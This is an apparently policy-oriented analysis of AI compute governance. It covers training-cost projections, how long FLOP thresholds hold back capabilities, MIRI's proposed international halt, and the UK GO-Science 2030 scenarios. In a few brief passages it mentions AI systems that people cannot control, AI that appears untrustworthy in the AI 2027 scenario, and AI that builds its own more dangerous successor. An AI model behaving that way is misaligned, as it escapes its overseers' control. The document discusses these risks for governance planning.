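Scharre started from GPT-4, using estimates that its final training run in 2022 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $50 million. He then extended three trends, in which spending on the largest runs doubled every 9.7 months, the FLOP a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months). Together, the last two trends cut the cost of a given capability about 3.7-fold a year.

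| Frontier model of | Cost at the time | Projected cost of an equivalent model later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (GPT-4) | $50 million | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 in 2026 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million in 2029, $2 million in 2031 |
| 2028 | $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

The cost of the newest model rises while the cost of each older one falls sharply, so he expected a few rich companies at the frontier and rapid proliferation behind it, a condition called *costly lead, cheap copy*. He assumed that new algorithms stay widely available and that their rate of improvement doesn't depend on growth in compute, but acknowledged that both assumptions could fail.

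The projection for GPT-4 has held up fairly well. DeepSeek's V3, a better model, reportedly cost $5.6 million at the end of 2024, compared with the projected $4 million. At the higher cloud price used earlier, V3 would have cost about four times the projection.

Scharre expected the first training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024, but the first publicly known one, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Interpolating between his figures for 2024 and 2027 gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The same method gives about 10²⁷ for 2026, but Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI knows of. Leading companies may have trained something larger without disclosing it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they have also put a lot of compute into experiments to find efficient training recipes, and that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly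 better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Scharre also considered developers who could get no chip newer than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, as would happen under perfectly effective export controls. In 2024, matching the frontier would cost them nearly four times as much as it cost others, and in 2027 about ten times as much. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, offsetting a tenfold cost difference would take 2.3 years, which fits his conclusion that such developers would trail by two to three years.

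Some of his dollar figures for these developers look too low. He projects that algorithms alone would cut the cost of matching a 2028 frontier model from $120 billion to $600 million in four years. That is a 200-fold drop, but his 8.4-month doubling time gives only about a 52-fold drop, to $2.3 billion. The larger drop matches the rate that includes better chips, which these developers can't buy.

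Chinese developers have actually trailed by about seven months, but the real controls had gaps, and distillation, which Scharre didn't model, may also have helped those developers. His figure of two to three years is therefore better read as an estimate of what a complete ban might achieve than as a forecast.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A regulator can deliberately leave a threshold unchanged. Scharre projected frontier runs of about 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s. Algorithmic improvements would then take roughly five more years to reduce the compute needed for the same capability to 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold kept at 10²⁶ would give early warning of capabilities well beyond those it first covered. He thought this would affect few developers, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run would still cost tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s.

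Epoch AI projected in May 2025 how many models such a threshold would cover. It estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the compute of the year's other models would be distributed below the largest as it has been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay near the frontier. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up.

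| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The counts include notable, publicly announced models and treat all versions built on one base model as a single model. A law that counted every version would cover more models.

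These projections are hard to check against events. The median scenario projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Three were known by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's public list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP also dates from then. No run larger than Grok 4's is known, but this is only weak evidence for the conservative scenario because developers disclose so little.

A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. In the median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A regulator could examine 11 models closely, but would no longer monitor developers training at the level that caused concern in 2025.

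### How long a capability stays in view

The catch-up formula also gives the lifetime of a threshold. Suppose a capability needs C FLOP today, regulators watch only runs above T, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. Developers can train the capability unwatched once C/gᵗ has fallen to T, which takes

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today out of reach for 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate given earlier for pre-training. It would hold for 2.6 years at the sixfold rate for general capability and 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate for matching an existing benchmark score. Scharre's rate of about 2.7-fold gives 4.7 years, in line with his estimate that a 10²⁴ FLOP model in 2028 would match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024.

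The table shows how the lifetime changes with the limit. The chip counts assume H100s at 30% of peak speed for 90 days.

| Regulators watch runs above | H100s for a run of that size | Lifetime at 3-fold gains | At 6-fold | At 60-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,300 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 430 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | 43 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

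Each tenfold cut in the limit extends its life by the same amount but covers many more training runs. The largest data centre in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), or more than 400 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Slowing research extends a limit's life more than lowering the limit does, because the lifetime is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the annual gain, g. If annual gains fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would last 11 years instead of four.

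Longer training runs and better chips both shorten the time a limit would hold. Regulators can't see FLOP directly, so they search for hidden runs by looking for chips, and a developer who trains for a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter as many. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the longer run shortens the limit's lifetime by 1.3 years. If the rule limits the number of chips regardless of their speed, adding the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware to the threefold algorithmic gains cuts the lifetime from 4.2 to 3.2 years.

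Models can also gain capability outside the training run that a limit counts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, is based on the belief that ever larger pre-training runs are the main way to improve models, and that recent events have undermined this belief. Limits that count post-training compute are less vulnerable to this problem, but they still don't cover inference.

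Other conditions would make a limit last longer. A developer below the limit gains less from innovations that help mainly in large training runs. If governments stopped the training of stronger models, hidden developers would also have no new models to distil, and threefold would probably be a better guess than sixtyfold. And if the dangerous capability needs 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts twice as long.

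These projections assume that people have to train a model themselves to get a capability. Once a company publishes a model's weights, limits on training compute no longer restrict access to that model's capabilities.

The lifetimes are also short compared with the time needed to build better verification. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are the least mature. One estimate in the paper is that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that about four more years would pass before enough chips had it. The total of about 5.5 to 8 years is longer than any of the lifetimes for a limit of 10²⁴.

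Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cloud companies' billing records, data on power use, and software that recognises training from a computer's activity. Such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their training runs.

### An agreement that limits research as well as hardware

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments may need to stop the development of more advanced AI altogether. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement for this in 2025. Barnett, who works at the same institute, summarises its main elements:

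- States prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices or inspectors check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training.
- They track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
- They restrict research that would weaken the limits, including work on more capable general-purpose AI and on distributed training.
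- They let one another verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider dangerous enough to restrict. Small training runs and runs for narrow, safe purposes could also continue.

As algorithms improve, developers can train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the permitted FLOP, so governments have to lower the limit. Eventually developers can train it on clusters too small to monitor, and governments then have to find and move ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model. Because the limit works only for a while, he concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to sustain a pause of more than a few months.

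He acknowledges that these would be hard to enforce. One proposal is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is possible because few people can advance the frontier. A government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might also expose it. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes, even those that contain nothing forbidden. If AI systems could do the research themselves, restrictions on people would achieve much less.

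The proposal therefore depends most on limiting algorithm research, the control that governments have least experience with. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a researcher can test an idea for a better algorithm on a small model in an ordinary office. The agreement would still gain time if it only slowed research, as the 1.5-fold example shows, but how much research would slow is unknown. Much of today's progress comes from a few large companies that a government could easily find, but researchers outside them would have more reason to look for methods that need few chips.

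### How governments could lose the option

Barnett examines what could make such an agreement impossible by the time governments want one. He describes 15 pathways in four groups and grades how easily governments could undo each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
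| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that acts autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; refusal of verification; lack of deterrence |

Although the grades are judgements, most are easy to understand. A government can change its mind about inspections, but an algorithm can't be made secret again once it is widely known. Reversible pathways still matter because they can lead to irreversible ones. A state that refuses verification or defeats monitoring might train a dangerous model, and later cooperation wouldn't undo that.

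Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that does, or be modified to do either. He argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such models, because controlling their use afterwards is much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a few GPUs in a single cluster. To control its use, regulators would have to monitor even small clusters, either to detect forbidden uses or to verify that the chips run only approved models.

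The other difficulty is accounting for every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training also leaves many copies on different chips, as well as saved intermediate versions. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it couldn't prove this to a rival state. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

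The difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to use it could shrink. If a model becomes dangerous only when it spends a great deal of compute on each task, the dangerous use may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch. A new approach to AI might also let developers train models with little compute. Barnett says the difference reflects how developers build AI today.

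He can't say when any of these pathways would become irreversible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, which capabilities it will have. He recommends that governments act early. They could track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, require developers to report on capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. He stresses that these steps wouldn't commit anyone to halting AI development. They would also help a government that only wants to slow or steer it, but would help less if that government relies on legal liability or companies' own reports.

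The same uncertainty weakens his premise that existing models are safe to leave in use. Under his definition, a model that greatly speeds up AI research is already dangerous, and he says the field can't reliably measure whether a model has reached that point. If an existing model has, the agreement would have to control use from the start, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

### Using the delay to adapt

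If a compute limit can hold back a capability for only a few years, and only restrictions on research can extend that period by much, governments might do better to prepare for many people to have the capability. They could strengthen public health and set up the defences that Pilz and colleagues recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also protect against people who stole a model or trained one in secret, and a country can begin them without a treaty.

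Scharre expects limits on compute to slow proliferation without stopping it. He notes that wider access to models trained with about 10²⁶ operations may not be a problem if they turn out to be harmless or if society builds defenses against them. He still thinks compute rules work better together with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on some model weights, and warns that waiting for concrete harm would mean regulating too late.

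The disagreement with Barnett is partly about whether a defence against dangerous AI exists. Companies can often fix software flaws in time, but it is much less clear how a society would adapt to an AI that could design a pandemic or build its own more dangerous successor. If no defence is possible, delay only postpones the harm, so someone who expects such models has good reason to accept harsher limits.

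Where a defence is possible, the time needed to prepare it determines how low the compute limit must be. If a government needs three years to prepare for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute required falls threefold each year, it must monitor runs above about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is feasible with current methods. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the limit is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 200 H100s running for 90 days. If it falls sixtyfold, the limit is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can complete in 18 days.

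## What published scenario sets assume about compute and the number of leaders

The projections above extend a few trends and hold everything else constant. But the number of companies leading AI in 2030 also depends on wars, investor sentiment and what developers choose to publish, none of which has a trend line to extend. To consider several such uncertainties together, planners often write scenarios, which are descriptions of different plausible futures. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030, one built in 2023 and the other published in 2026. Both use a method called general morphological analysis.

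### How the pairwise check works

The analyst lists the uncertainties that matter and gives each a few possible outcomes. Choosing one outcome for each uncertainty produces a candidate scenario. With n uncertainties and k outcomes for each, there are kⁿ candidates, so six uncertainties with five outcomes each give 15,625.

There are too many candidates to read, so the analyst compares the uncertainties two at a time, judging whether each outcome of one could coexist with each outcome of the other. This takes n(n − 1)/2 × k² judgements, or 375 in the same example. If two outcomes can't coexist, the analyst discards every candidate that contains both. Each such pair appears in 625 candidates in this example. Ritchey (2022) says in *General Morphological Analysis* that the check can cut a typical set of candidates by 90% or even 99%.

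Ritchey gives three kinds of reason for striking out a pair:

- *Logical.* The outcomes contradict each other. If even the frontier needs only modest compute, it can't also be true that nobody reaches the frontier without a billion-dollar training run.
- *Empirical.* The outcomes could coexist in principle, but experts find it very unlikely. Small start-ups might lead a field where each training run costs tens of billions of dollars, for example if a government lent them its chips.
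- *Normative.* The analyst rules the combination out because of a value or a norm, for example by excluding futures in which governments let anyone train a model that could help design a pathogen. Ritchey warns that analysts must use such constraints with care and label them clearly.

Empirical judgements can go out of date, unlike logical contradictions. According to Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015), the check also tests whether the analyst has defined the outcomes well. If experts can't agree on whether two outcomes fit together, one of the outcomes may combine several things.

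### The 2023 set and its access axis

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as a quick project for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. With advice from over 70 experts, the team collected 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, level of use and global cooperation. The team defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible scenarios. A check for internal consistency left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

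With only two outcomes per axis, the check saves no work, because people must judge 40 pairs instead of 32 candidates. It is useful because it makes people give reasons. A few judgements also have a large effect, since each struck pair removes eight of the 32 candidates. As few as four well-chosen pairs could reduce the 32 to 13.

The access axis combined who controls AI systems with what it takes to build them. At the "controlled access" end, big technology companies own most systems and people use them through the companies' own services. Each model takes more investment, compute requirements are higher, and chips and data are scarce. At the "open access" end, there are more start-ups and open-source developers, each model takes less investment, compute requirements are lower, and chips and data are plentiful.

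GO-Science built the link between compute and concentration into a single axis. The consistency check compares only outcomes on different axes, so the experts never had to judge whether high compute requirements could coexist with open access, or low requirements with control by a few companies. If compute had been a separate axis, there would have been 64 candidate scenarios and 60 pairs of outcomes, four of which would have tested the link directly.

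One of the missing combinations already existed. Meta trained Llama 2 at great expense and published its weights in July 2023, and GO-Science itself cites the model as an example of open developers gaining on closed ones. This combination of high compute requirements for the leader and open access for everyone else is the *costly lead, cheap copy* condition, which the efficiency measurements fit best, but the access axis could not represent it.

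### Which outcomes the experts paired

The experts thought higher capability fitted best with controlled access, because they expected more compute to keep producing better models, at least in the short term, and big companies had the compute. They paired lower capability with open access, reasoning that open-source developers would catch up with the big labs if scaling stopped working and no new breakthrough came.

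They also paired controlled access with more global cooperation, since agreeing on rules is easier when few companies control the systems. But they paired higher capability with less cooperation, because powerful systems could set off an arms race. These two judgements conflict on whether countries would cooperate in a future with high capability and controlled access, the pairing they found most natural. Checking pairs can't resolve the conflict, because the answer depends on all three outcomes at once.

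Before writing its scenarios, GO-Science also listed some developments it considered fairly certain and assumed, to some extent, in all of them. Two of these premises concern the number of leaders. One was that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier. The other was that the leading companies would quickly catch up if the open-source community made a notable advance, and the performance effect gives a good reason for this assumption.

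### Two scenarios that break the link

When GO-Science turned the five combinations into stories, it separated compute from access in places.

| 2023 scenario | Compute in the story | Who is at the frontier in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A chip shortage pushes open-source researchers towards methods that need less | Open-source developers, with the big labs a few weeks behind |
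| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres favours narrower systems that need somewhat less | Big technology companies |
| AI "Wild West" | Plays no part | Big labs, start-ups and open-source developers in many countries |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | The best system needs vast amounts | One big company, with others close behind |
| AI Disappoints | Demand grows slowly | Big labs, with open-source developers catching up |

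In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, a conflict disrupts chip supplies in 2025 and only the big labs can afford what is left. Open-source researchers, joined by several well-known developers who left those labs, work on systems that need less compute and data. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents. The scenario combines high capability with open access, which is not the pairing the experts preferred.

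It is also the closest either set comes to *cheap lead*, and the lead lasts only a few weeks. The big labs then adopt the new design, as the leaders would in the breakthrough argument discussed earlier. The harm comes from people who used the tools in those weeks or still have them afterwards. The story depends on scarcity producing a large gain in efficiency. DeepSeek V3's efficiency was close to the industry trend, although people often cite the company's work under export controls as an example of such a gain.

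*AI Disrupts the Workforce* combines lower compute needs with continued control by the big companies. Data-centre shortages and high prices lead developers to build narrow systems that need less compute than the largest general-purpose models. These systems can still need far more compute than a start-up has, and smaller developers can't afford the compute or the data.

### What changed in the 2026 update

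GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with AISI and the UK's technology ministry, keeps the method but replaces the two-way axes with scales from 1 to 5. It makes job losses a separate uncertainty, for a total of six. It also moves "constraints", which include compute, from the access uncertainty to capability, on the grounds that constraints correlate more directly with capability.

A score of 5 for distribution now means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open-weight and closed models are about equally good, and everyone can afford them. A score of 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise development. The scale still refers to high costs, but the amount of compute a model needs no longer defines either end.

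| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Compute in the story | Who is at the frontier in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Limits on compute help slow progress after 2028 | The US, with a narrow lead |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Conflict disrupts the chip supply | Many US, European and Chinese companies |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Scaling continues, but data centres and power are short | Several US companies |
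| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Scaling continues, and few can pay for the training runs | Two US companies |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | Scaling continues and AI automates AI research | One US public-private partnership, with China close behind |

The scores are rough. GO-Science gives *Slow Burn* a 3 for distribution in the scenario itself but a 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor.

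GO-Science treated the two uncertainties separately, so it could pair the same capability with different numbers of leaders. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* describe AI's abilities in nearly the same words and attribute them to the same mix of scaling and better algorithms. Yet one has several leading companies and the other has two, whose market share and private data have driven some competitors out of business. In *Transformation Economy*, open-weight models are about 18 months behind. The catch-up formula gives a similar lag, 15 to 25 months, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, no distillation and no budget growth. The lag measured in 2026 is four to seven months, so it would have to more than double to match the scenario.

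The scales now tie compute to capability instead. A capability score of 1 means that constraints slow progress, so the scale cannot represent a world where chips are scarce but better algorithms keep progress fast. The scales also describe whether compute is scarce more than how much a given capability requires. The two can change independently, so a frontier model might need an enormous amount of compute when chips are plentiful.

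None of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios combines high capability with a widely shared frontier. GO-Science merged the 2023 scenario that did, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, into *Take-Off* because the two overlapped. The merged scenario mainly keeps the danger from AI systems that people can't control, and drops the open-source developers and their low-compute breakthrough. In the new report, the possibility appears only among the examples of shocks that officials might test their plans against, as the question of what would happen if big technology companies *didn't* catch up quickly with a rival that got ahead.

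### How the experts' pairings held up

GO-Science also revised its list of outcomes that fit together.

| Question | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes with higher capability? | Access controlled by big companies | The same |
| What goes with lower capability? | Open access | More open access, though this isn't guaranteed |
| Is AI safer when capability is lower? | No, less safe | Yes, more secure |
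| What happens to cooperation when access is open? | Not listed (controlled access goes with more) | Less cooperation |

The answer on safety reversed between the 2023 and 2026 reports, although the explanation hardly changed. Both reports say that many dangers come from higher capability but that misuse could still grow if capability stayed low. The 2023 pairing was based on the point about misuse, and the 2026 pairing on the point about higher capability. A panel could easily have decided either way in both years, and ruling out a pair like this one would have removed eight of the 32 original candidates.

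The 2023 axis paired slower progress with open access. That was an empirical judgement, and GO-Science now notes that the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed despite rapid progress. Distillation, growing budgets and open publication were enough to keep followers within months of the leaders. The axis had left little room for developers to copy models they couldn't have trained themselves.

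GO-Science adds that the same lag matters less when progress is slow. A developer six months behind the frontier may lack an important capability if progress is fast, but very little if it is slow. The number of developers with roughly leading models can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### A chip shortage as a route to many leaders

In *Open Frontier*, the leading companies slow down and the others catch up. Conflict disrupts the chip supply after 2028, and the best closed models are scarce and expensive to run. Businesses find they don't need them for most purposes and turn to open-weight models that use less compute. The leading companies lose value, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030 US, European and Chinese companies compete on similar terms, and Chinese models are the usual choice outside the US and Europe.

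This frontier opens up because more developers become able to build a model about as good as the best one, not because training becomes cheap. That matters for a regulator, since the largest training runs may still need as many chips as before and still be easy to find.

The timing is plausible, since a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a 2028 model by about 2030 if algorithms improved threefold a year. But the leader can use the same algorithms on its existing chips, so the performance effect would keep it ahead. The followers would draw level only if something else happened, such as extra effective compute no longer improving models much, the shortage hitting the leaders harder, or the leaders losing the revenue that pays for their training runs. GO-Science's scenario relies mostly on the last of these, through the fall in the leaders' valuations.

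Shortages could also protect the leaders. In its evidence on distribution, GO-Science says that very high hardware costs may concentrate development in rich companies, but that constraints severe enough to stall progress could let open-weight developers catch up. Its scenarios include both possibilities. *Slow Burn* also has a market correction and a similar slowdown after 2028, but there the start-ups collapse, the large technology companies prove resilient, and the US keeps a narrow lead. In the 2023 set, one shortage led to an open-source breakthrough and another left big companies in charge. Planners therefore can't infer much about how many developers will lead from chip scarcity alone. They also need to know who gets the chips and whether better models still attract customers.

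### Regulation in the two sets

Neither set treats regulation as a separate uncertainty. GO-Science leaves out any new action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see how it performs. The axis closest to regulation is global cooperation, which includes whether countries align their rules.

This caused a problem when GO-Science tested the 2023 scenarios with the public. Researchers ran workshops with 32 people in three places and wanted them to discuss laws, but the original uncertainties didn't allow this. They replaced the access uncertainty with "constraints", which covered anything that could slow AI down, including stricter regulation and limited access to data and powerful computers.

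Other governments also act in the 2026 scenarios, and sometimes they change the number of leaders. In *Take-Off*, the leading US companies have become one public-private partnership, so compute needs alone didn't reduce the leaders to one. The US government decides who may use the partnership's best systems. Allied governments get limited access months later, and the public later still. In *Open Frontier*, export controls add to the chip shortage, and Western rules have little force over the Chinese models that much of the world uses. In *Augmented Growth*, allies agree on safety standards for the most capable systems but struggle to confirm that other countries comply.

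According to the 2023 report, if advanced open-source systems with low compute requirements emerge, rules might have to cover anyone who develops or uses them, and policymakers would need ways to track or shut down models after release. If a single company controls a very general system, the problem is how to regulate an organisation with that much power. These scenarios raise useful questions about a proposed rule, but because neither set varies the rules themselves, they can't show whether compute governance would work in one future and fail in another. Testing that would require adding regulation as a third variable.

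### A scenario built on a compute forecast

The AI 2027 scenario starts from numerical forecasts, including 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027. It assumes that the leading companies use a growing share of the world's chips and that AI systems speed up AI research. In the story, one American company stays slightly ahead of a Chinese national project that has much less compute and steals the American company's model weights. The scenario implies that a state with good spies can copy a leading model with far less compute than it took to develop.

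The scenario has two endings, which differ mainly in how the US responds to signs that its AI is untrustworthy. In one, the government pools other American companies' compute under the leader, which slows down to build safer systems. In the other, the race continues. Development stays concentrated in both endings, and the government's main intervention concentrates it further.

A numerical forecast is easier to check than a score from 1 to 5. AI 2027's chip total for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimate of the chips sold by then. That supports its forecast of chip production but is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. For example, the same chips could have been spread among ten companies or concentrated in one.

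### Where expert judgement repeats its premises

Scenarios can include events that trend lines leave out. Both GO-Science sets describe a sudden loss of investor confidence in AI and conflicts that disrupt the chip supply, and in the 2026 set notable developers also decide to stop publishing weights. Any of these could change the number of leaders faster than algorithmic progress does. Writing out a scenario's steps also exposes weak ones, such as the step in *Open Frontier* where the leader fails to use new algorithms on its old chips.

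It is harder to learn from how often an outcome appears across scenarios. GO-Science expects the frontier to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while many capabilities behind it become cheap and widely available. This fits the record of catch-up well, but GO-Science's high-capability scenarios are concentrated because experts had told it that high capability goes with concentration. Four similar scenarios based on the same panel and evidence are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The proportion of scenarios with few leaders isn't a probability either, because GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is and the 2023 vote chose scenarios for diversity and interest.

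Users of a scenario set can narrow it further. The UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its own plans. It wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, so it assumed high AI capability and chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. That choice was reasonable for its purpose, but it left out the only scenario in which many developers lead, because GO-Science had paired that outcome with slow progress.

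## Which combinations of compute needs, number of leaders and regulation hold together

Neither of GO-Science's scenario sets varies regulation, so they can't show which rules would work in which future. Adding regulation as a third uncertainty, alongside compute needs and the number of leaders, makes it possible to test this. Three compute conditions, three possible numbers of leaders and five kinds of regulation give 45 combinations. Comparing the uncertainties two at a time takes 9 + 15 + 15 = 39 judgements.

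The judgements below are illustrative and based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Each has a short reason, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and count again.

### What each outcome means

The compute conditions are *costly lead, costly copy*; *costly lead, cheap copy*; and *cheap lead*. A leader is a developer whose best model is about as good as the best anywhere, so a developer that copies last year's best model isn't a leader. "One dominant" means no other developer matches the leader's best model within a year. "A few" means two to about ten developers within months of one another, and "many" means dozens or more.

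The five kinds of regulation are:

- *Thresholds on developers.* Anyone who trains a model above a set number of FLOP must test it, report on it or pay for audits.
- *Denial of chips.* One group of countries keeps advanced chips from a rival.
- *An international limit.* States forbid training above an agreed number of FLOP and move AI chips into monitored data centres.
- *Rules on use, liability and resilience.* Governments punish harmful uses, make suppliers pay for damage and strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.
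- *Limits on publication.* Governments stop developers from releasing dangerous weights or methods.

Governments usually combine several of these, but the check applies to the one a government mainly relies on. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, points out that something one actor can control may be a fixed circumstance for another. For example, Washington can choose whether to deny chips to a developer in Beijing, who has to work within that decision.

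A regulatory regime is consistent with a given level of compute needs or number of leaders if it could achieve its main purpose under those conditions for several years. It is conditional if it could do so only with the help of something else, and inconsistent if it could not do so even with that help. Being able to pass the law is not enough, because a legislature can pass any law under any conditions. A level of compute needs and a number of leaders are consistent with each other if both could last together for several years.

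### Compute needs and the number of leaders

| | One dominant | A few | Many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly lead, costly copy | Consistent: one company can outspend the rest and guard its methods | Consistent: several companies can pay for the largest runs | Inconsistent: too few budgets are large enough |
| Costly lead, cheap copy | Conditional on the leader keeping its best models private or improving them faster than others copy | Consistent: this is the position in 2026 | Conditional on the leaders stalling, so that followers draw level |
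| Cheap lead | Conditional on the leader keeping its method secret | Conditional on only a few groups knowing the method | Consistent: anyone with modest compute can use a public method |

If leading takes little compute (*cheap lead*), one developer can stay dominant only by keeping its method secret. It can't protect its lead by outspending rivals, because a rival who knew the method could afford to use it. A regulator who identifies leading developers by counting chips might never find this one.

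Whether many followers can catch up while leaders keep spending more depends partly on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If performance has an upper bound, such as a 100% success rate, the gap between them eventually closes. If it has no bound, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

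They calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a follower makes about 1.4 times as many errors as a leader with ten times its compute. If the leader fails at 10% of tasks and the follower at 14%, the gap is four percentage points. Once both have cut their failure rates tenfold, to 1% and 1.4%, the gap is only 0.4 points. But the length of task a model can complete at a fixed success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so the leader can still handle tasks about 1.4 times as long.

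Two developers can therefore be nearly equal for a customer with short tasks but clearly unequal for one with long projects. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example of a gap that no longer matters for most purposes. Larger engines may still beat smaller ones, but even a cheap smartphone can beat a world champion.

So one has to run the check separately for each use of AI. Helping someone reproduce a known software flaw takes a fixed level of capability, which many developers will eventually reach, but the number of systems an attacker can break into at once has no obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues add that even a gap that eventually closes widens first, and may take a long time to close.

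### Compute needs and regulation

| | Costly lead, costly copy | Costly lead, cheap copy | Cheap lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds on developers | Consistent: everyone who has the capability trained above the line | Conditional on the government only needing to reach the first developer | Inconsistent: capable models take less compute than any workable line |
| Denial of chips | Consistent: a rival needs the chips it can't buy | Conditional on a delay of some months being enough | Inconsistent: the rival already has enough chips |
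| International limit | Consistent: large runs are few and efficiency improves slowly | Conditional on limits on research as well | Conditional on being in force before the breakthrough, and on training still taking more than a handful of chips |
| Use, liability and resilience | Consistent: suppliers are few and there is time to prepare | Consistent: defences also work against people who copy | Conditional on defences already being in place |
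| Limits on publication | Consistent: they help to keep copying expensive | Conditional on developers in other countries not publishing either | Conditional on the method still being secret |

Under *costly lead, cheap copy*, compute thresholds cover the company that trains the first model with a worrying capability but mostly miss those who copy it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so modifying a copy adds almost nothing to the compute counted toward the threshold. The threshold works for a government that wants early warning of new capabilities, but within months of the first release it stops working for one that wants to know who has them.

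According to Fogelson and colleagues, denying a rival chips can sustain a lasting gap where extra performance always matters, but only delays the rival where a fixed level of performance is enough. Running a copied model also takes little hardware. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that techniques such as storing a model's weights in fewer bits are quickly moving capabilities from large systems into models that run on consumer devices, which export licences don't cover.

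Under *cheap lead*, denying Chinese companies more chips would do little to stop them from matching the frontier. If matching it takes 1,600 H100s for 90 days, the roughly one million H100-equivalents they held at the end of 2025 would be enough for more than 600 such runs at once.

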